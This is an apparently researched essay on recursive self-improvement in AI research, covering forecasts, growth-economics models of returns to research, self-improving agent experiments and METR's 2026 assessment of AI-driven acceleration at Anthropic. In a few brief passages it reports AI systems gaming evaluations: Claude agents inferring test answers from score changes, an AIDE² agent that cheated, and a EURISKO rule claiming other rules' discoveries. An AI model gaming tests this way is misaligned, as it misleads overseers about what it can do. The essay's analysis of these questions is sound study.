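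This argument is convincing for medicine, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Their employers have detailed records of that work, pay them very high salaries and face little regulation of how it is done, so AI research could be one of the first jobs to be automated.

### Brakes inside AI companies

Nathan Lambert replied to *AI 2027* in his April 2025 Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*. He expected AI to make research easier and faster, but his experience training language models led him to doubt that progress would explode, and he described several constraints that would prevent it.

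One argument is that research is messy. Lambert worked on Tülu 3, a project to post-train open models, where a small set of synthetic examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. AI systems are good at improving a metric someone has already chosen, but he doubts that this would ever have led them to train GPT-3.

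Lambert also expects each improvement to matter less as AI systems gain more parts. GPT-4 answered every question with a single set of weights, whereas later versions of ChatGPT also relied on search, code execution and memory. Lambert takes the idea from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who called it the "complexity brake".

Companies also ration compute. Customers and safe, well-understood improvements compete for the same chips, so Lambert thought it unlikely that a company would give AI researchers billions of dollars of compute to use as they liked. He proposed a test. If research produced a strong feedback loop, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority.

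Lambert's later *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models are becoming central to developing their successors. But he expects waste and repetition to increase as companies add agents and compute, so that progress will look more linear than exponential.

A reader of the 2025 essay replied that the largest speed-ups in *AI 2027* come from AI that beats people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts. If that is right, Lambert and *AI 2027* differ mainly on how much automated coding would help and how long the remaining skills would take to arrive. The reader expected superhuman coders to make AI R&D about three times as fast, not five.

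Patel thinks AI research has more useful scores than sceptics allow. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that raise one score often help elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, says most of the work is in defining a score that models can't game. The Claude agents that worked out test answers by watching their score change are an example.

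### How strong the feedback loop looks from outside

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated from the best data available in September that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

On this estimate, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement only a tenth to a fifth as large. An initial gain of 10% would grow to a total of 11% to 12.5% and then stop, unless people or new chips added more.

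In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarises the reasons. OpenAI's figures show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each increase in capability should add less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

The best reply is that the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself multiplies gains from other sources. If each improvement led to another half as large, every outside gain would eventually double, and if each led to another 80% as large, it would grow fivefold. A tenfold shortfall may also be smaller than it sounds. If the loop's strength doubled every year, the gap would close in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. Nobody knows whether it is growing that fast, and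 diminishing returns could slow that growth.

People outside AI companies also see the evidence late. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a forecast based on public models reflects an earlier stage of automation. This delay could grow if companies keep their best models private for longer.

The loop could be fast even if it doesn't sustain itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, but that growth can be faster than exponential without running away. A gradualist could therefore be right that there is no sudden break and still underestimate how fast AI will improve.

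### Why the same facts lead to different forecasts

At the Georgetown workshop, most participants with strong opinions expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

As AI does more and more of the research, a productivity gain of perhaps 20% could grow to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. Automation could also advance in the same way while new discoveries become too hard to find, so that capabilities level off. Both scenarios look the same early on, so we can't predict which will happen from the share of research that AI does now.

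In the other two pictures, people remain necessary, either because some existing tasks resist automation, as in Amdahl's law, or because new tasks that need people keep appearing. If a company's researchers spend all their time on the few jobs AI can't do, the company might be in either situation, or it might be a year from needing no researchers.

Each group can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. If AI takes over another ten research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can say that these were the easy ones, with clear instructions and answers that are quick to check. By that argument, automating them faster only means the company reaches the hard tasks sooner. Someone who expects fast progress can dismiss AI's failures as temporary, as with the mouse and keyboard. It is very hard to tell whether a limit exists before it starts to slow research.

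Toner and colleagues still think evidence can be useful. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, that supports the expanding pie. It would also help to know whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. If AI needed months of trial and error in each field, governments would have more time to respond.

### The gradualists' record by late 2026

The evidence so far supports the weak-links argument. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that Anthropic's code output per engineer rose more than 45-fold, yet METR found that the company's progress had only about doubled. Some of the extra code may be padding, but a gap that large suggests that something other than coding soon limited progress. Each unit of progress has also required more research spending than the last, according to an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and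 Alex Imas that Smith cites.

The prediction of no visible acceleration has held up less well. Garicano and Imas also find that AI progress has sped up, although they doubt that an explosion is coming. METR's finding contradicts Naam more directly, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the late-2025 acceleration. But the finding relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and the company's unpublished data, so outsiders can't check it properly.

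Lambert was wrong about mathematics. In 2025 he saw no sign that language models would become far better than people in a narrow field, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had in Go. By November 2026, Patel could cite a Millennium Prize problem that AI had solved in 88 hours. Lambert's doubts about research without clear scores have held up better, since models still do much worse on messy tasks.

Evidence from Lambert's test of company priorities has also started to count against his view. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in September that AI able to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell, according to a post quoted in the introduction to Naam's essay. Lambert expected a company to want the opposite, though stating this priority is not the same as giving agents free use of the chips.

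Erdil and Barnett's predicted order looks wrong so far, too. AI now does much of the work inside the companies that build it, but Patel still finds it worse than people at almost everything else. Smith's blog, Noahpinion, likewise describes a world that has changed surprisingly little despite very capable AI. The prediction could still come true, because large waves of automation could arrive before AI takes over all of R&D.

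Erdil has changed his forecast. In 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected to wait until at least 2045 and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

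## Whether more research labour yields accelerating progress

Whether progress accelerates once AI takes over all AI research depends on the returns to research effort, r, which nobody has measured well. Even if two forecasters agree on the year of that takeover, one may expect millions of AI researchers to find improvements faster and faster, while the other expects them to use up the easy improvements and slow down.

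Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the disagreement with a toy model in their 2025 paper for Forethought. A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

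If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and four write the following 4.5 in a little over a month. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must stop being realistic before then. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, but only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

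### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues express this with a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

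Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, A^β keeps rising and growth slows down. But once AI does all the research, E grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

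The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Since r is defined as λ/β, this means r must be above 1.

Much depends on the assumption that E is proportional to A, which holds if better software only makes AI researchers cheaper to run. If it makes them smarter instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a given gain in quality is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they admit is questionable. Toby Ord says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models based on efficiency really describe a "labour explosion". He treats them as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

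### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

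4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ and everything else unchanged.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | about 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1 | 100% | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
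| 0.71 | 0.7 | 123% | 2 years | 9 years |

Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold in every row, but r alone doesn't determine how long that takes. If λ and β were both half as large as in the first row, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months instead of 17.

A λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect λ to be 1 at most. The estimate may be too high because AI companies gained chips as well as researchers over the same period, and it attributes the combined effect to the researchers.

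Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when a huge AI workforce first takes over. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling after full automation takes only a month. If r is 0.7 and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they very roughly compare to today's yearly progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3, the doublings take 30 days, 19 days, 12 days and so on.

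### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson give a very rough example for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. They warn readers not to take this estimate too seriously.

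They put more weight on Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without more chips. The final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown, and depends as much on the adjustments as on the data.

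Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in each area. This count can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also improved the software. If those fields grew faster than the area itself, research effort grew faster than the count, and the true r is lower than estimated, while slower growth in those fields would mean r is higher.

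Existing estimates for AI also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. Economists have tested this kind of model only on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than anything in the table.

Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. An explosion is therefore more likely if AI takes over research soon, while software can still improve a lot.

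### Gains that need bigger training runs

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that pre-training algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones.

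This difference greatly changes the estimate of r. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.5-fold a year is 44% as fast as 2.5-fold. An estimate of 1.39 based on the largest training runs would therefore fall to about 0.6 if researchers used the small ones instead, assuming the same growth in research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

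capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Automated researchers, however good, would soon run out of useful improvements.

But companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were looking for them. With compute growing fast, they had little reason to look for methods that would keep improving on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for such methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Gundlach's result is a good reason to think existing estimates of r are too high for a software intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show by how much.

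### Substituting thought for experiments

The equation for r also has no term for experiment compute. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how well research labour can replace compute.

One study used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the mix of researchers and compute changed as their relative prices changed. If companies use far more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, researchers and compute are probably substitutes. If companies keep roughly the same mix whatever the prices, the two are probably complements.

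In the baseline version of Whitfill and Wu's model, which counts total research compute, labour and compute came out as substitutes. They came out as complements in another version, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and so counts how many experiments of that size a company can afford.

An invented example shows how the same data can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution is log(100)/log(10), or 2, so compute and researchers are substitutes. Now suppose the largest training runs and the experiments needed to prepare for them also become 100 times bigger. Each experiment then costs ten times as much relative to a researcher, and companies run the same number per researcher as before. The elasticity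 is zero, so the two are complements.

Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem, because while they reduce the compute a given experiment needs, they also let the company train a more advanced model on the same chips, and the experiments for that model grow by the same factor.

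Whether experiments have to grow is still unclear. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If new ideas could be tested with as little compute, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. However, predicting how a known design will behave at a larger scale is probably easier than predicting whether a new design will keep its advantage there. Gundlach's finding that some gains appear mainly in large runs strengthens this concern.

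A company could get better evidence by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive with human researchers and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead.

### How strong the loop is now

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the feedback loop while people still do much of the work. In the September 2026 version of their paper, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if

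return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Because the terms are multiplied, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

The return to research is the same ratio as r, except that research effort includes compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capabilities from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of effective training compute adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive.

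Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to be strong enough, switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If those 16 points produced the whole fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, and the loop had about 56% of the strength it needed.

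The staff probably overestimated their gains. Under Redwood Research's exponents, even a real fourfold gain would make research only 2.15 times as fast. Each point was then worth about 5%, and the loop had 31% of the necessary strength. Naam estimated 10–20%, also in September.

The conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year across all parts of AI development, not just pre-training. That would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lower the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from 15% per point to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the 5% estimate would still be below it.

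Even full automation of research labour might not make progress accelerate if the return to research is only 1. Suppose AI does all the research labour, labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort, and experiment compute is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort only 1.46-fold. The feedback loop has 55% of the strength needed for acceleration, so the return to research would have to exceed about 1.8. The AI researchers might also get better at their work, which could close some or all of the gap.

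The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year of progress, so the newest models may add more per point.

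Some direct evidence is less encouraging about adding more AI labour. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress largely stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and stronger models might keep finding improvements for longer.

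Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in broad capabilities.

### Delays between rounds

The equation for r also leaves out how long a company takes to turn an improvement into a working system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

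For capabilities to approach infinity by some date, the loop must go round infinitely many times before that date. The rounds must therefore keep getting shorter, with their length falling towards zero fast enough for them all to fit. Ord gives an example that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI does the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every round takes at least three months, capabilities cannot approach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain from each round.

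Growth could still be very fast. Suppose each round takes three months, and successive rounds improve the system twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold. After a year, the system is 32,768 times better. This growth is much faster than exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord finds a less dramatic path plausible. In it, AI progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as automation shortens each round of research. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a faster exponential, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out. If the faster exponential were ten times today's pace, it would compress years of progress into months even though acceleration had stopped.

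Companies have some control over the length of a round. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut training time by two-thirds, for example from three months to one, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

Faster progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining. Burtsev shows that extra chips or researchers can speed up progress without making each improvement lead to a larger one. The loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone notices, because the acceleration is weak at first. It may even become self-sustaining across the industry when no single company's loop is. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other company, through published research and shared software. Neither company's loop sustains itself, but each improvement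 leads to 1.1 more across the two companies.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, steady growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Forecasters who predict "accelerating progress" should therefore specify the measure they are using.

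### Agents that rewrite other agents

A more direct test is to have one AI system improve another, then check whether the improved system is better at making further improvements. Very few experiments do this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover fundamentally different goals, from revising a single answer to automating AI research.

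The company Weco AI published one of the best-known experiments, AIDE², in July 2026. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system spent eight days rewriting its own research agent without human help, and the rewritten agent beat a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years. Noqta calls the experiment the first real evidence of self-improving AI.

AIDE² has an inner agent that does machine-learning engineering by writing many candidate programs, testing them and refining the most promising. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the changes that improve its results. According to AI Engineer, every version gets a fixed evaluation budget, so a new version can't do better just by running more tests. Huxiu reports that the run produced seven successive improvements, that the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks, and that the agent cheated less often.

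But Weco's result doesn't yet show an agent getting better at improving agents. The inner agent became better at machine-learning engineering, which is a different job. Huxiu notes that nobody has shown that the improved agent is better at producing the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a similar standard, that each successor must be able to make comparable further improvements with less work.

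A fair test would give the original and improved agents the same budget and have both rewrite the same program, because further improvements to an already improved program are usually harder to find. If the original agent raised the program's score by 10 points and the improved agent raised it by 13, the improved agent would be 30% better at this job. Even a 30% advantage would not make progress accelerate if the next improvement took twice as much work.

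Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that comes closer to a true loop. Its coding agents read and modify their own code, and new versions join an archive from which later ones can develop. An agent that gets better at coding could therefore get better at changing itself. However, the system scores each new agent on ordinary tasks, not on how good its successors are.

These experiments can also mislead if the test stays the same. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. Someone watching the scores level off might conclude that r is below 1, when the fixed test caused the plateau.

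Scores can also overstate progress. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules. One rule earned a rating close to the maximum by adding its name to discoveries that other rules had made. Repeating Weco's eight-day run with the improved agent doing the rewriting would be a fairly cheap test of recursive improvement, but the final scores should come from tasks that neither agent has seen.

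## How much AI already speeds up AI development

Weco's experiment lasted eight days and improved a single agent. Finding out whether AI has sped up a whole company's progress is harder, because the newest models and the records of how staff built them are secret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine many of those records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI R&D has already passed a threshold.

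### What METR examined

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team worked only from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse requests and redact non-public information, but METR controlled the methods and conclusions.

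Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists details relevant to METR's independence. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It dated unreleased models by when most employees could first use them.

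Anthropic's scores on the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, 1.9 times that pace is about 80-fold a year.

### How firm the estimate is

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
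|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Solving the few tasks that models still fail counts as a larger step if those tasks are assumed to be far harder than the rest, rather than slightly harder. Differences in this assumption produce most of the spread from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

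METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment came out. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit a year later. OpenAI's faster pace lasted even though the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much with research, so Anthropic's lasting faster pace doesn't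 show that AI is the cause.

The rise in scores could also be a one-time jump from a single large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models' scores kept climbing quickly, which rules that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. In that case, progress accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

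All these figures describe well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

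METR reasoned partly by elimination, confidently ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

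METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says these details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

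Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Even METR, which saw the evidence, calls it a guess, so it is much less certain than the finding that scores have risen faster.

### How much faster researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) estimates the necessary labour uplift in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

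1. Training compute has not grown faster, so better algorithms have to account for all the extra progress. They would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9.
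3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labour uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so after several months it might need to be about 10.

An uplift of 10 would be as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed outside. Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's own estimate of 12. But Redwood Research's exponents imply that an uplift of 12 would make AI progress almost three times as fast, and that doubling its speed would take an uplift of only 5.3. The match therefore depends on how much the third step adds, which is the part of the calculation with the least evidence.

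Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Under the company's policy, the threshold is crossed if capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below twofold. Brinsa adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

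If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, "the fastest sustained rate" could be higher than METR's baseline, and the company might still be somewhat short of a doubling. A doubling matters for Anthropic's commitments, but AI research doesn't change suddenly at that point. A tipping point would be the level at which each gain in speed leads to a larger one, and METR's figures don't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

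### No bottleneck in sight

METR found no obvious barrier that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The Associated Press reports that this finding covers limits on compute and data (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't tell how large a speed-up METR was considering when it looked for limits.

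The speed-up is some evidence that compute does not strictly limit the pace of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that research labour has grown much faster while compute has stayed on its old trend. If progress could go only as fast as the slower of the two, the extra labour would have made little difference.

We can use Redwood Research's weights to estimate how much this rules out. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, research must be going about 2.05 times as fast. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.4 between labour and experiment compute, even unlimited labour could make research only 1.7 times as fast, so an elasticity that low is ruled out. At Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.7, the ceiling is 6.4 times, well above the 2.05 needed. Compute could therefore still become a serious limit at several times today's pace. Davidson has always thought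 a later limit like this more plausible, and adds that some better algorithms might be found only in ever larger training runs.

Davidson now expects full automation of AI R&D much sooner, because the recent gain in research labour per point on the index was much larger than expected. But Davidson has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because the evidence that more labour leads to more research, and more research to more capable models, has improved less.

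### Four measurements from three companies

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, assessed by METR | How fast its benchmark index rises | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D work that Claude leads | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | How much its research organisation uses agents | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday |
| Google DeepMind | How fast its internal capability index rises | steady, with no significant speed-up |

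These figures measure different things. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reports Anthropic's second series, which describes who does the work. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give a labour uplift of only 1.35. To reach Cotra's tenfold uplift, the other 74% would also have to go more than seven times as fast. So if the uplift is real, much of it probably comes from work that people still direct, or from researchers shifting towards the tasks Claude does best.

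OpenAI's September 2026 account of research acceleration mostly describes how its researchers use AI. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so heavy use alone is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind's measurement is the most similar to METR's, but its result was different. In October 2026 the company reported that its capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

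The October report and the November interview can both be right. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. The two companies could also really differ, because Anthropic may have better coding agents or may have reorganised its research more. They also use different indexes and compare different periods. Scoring both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks, and recording when staff first used each model, would settle much of this.

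### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

On November 10, the AI Futures Project responded to METR's assessment with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. The figure follows from METR's main estimates. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, which gives 1.72. The table shows the result for other combinations of estimates.

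| Overall pace compared with before | AI caused 50% of the acceleration | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.9 |

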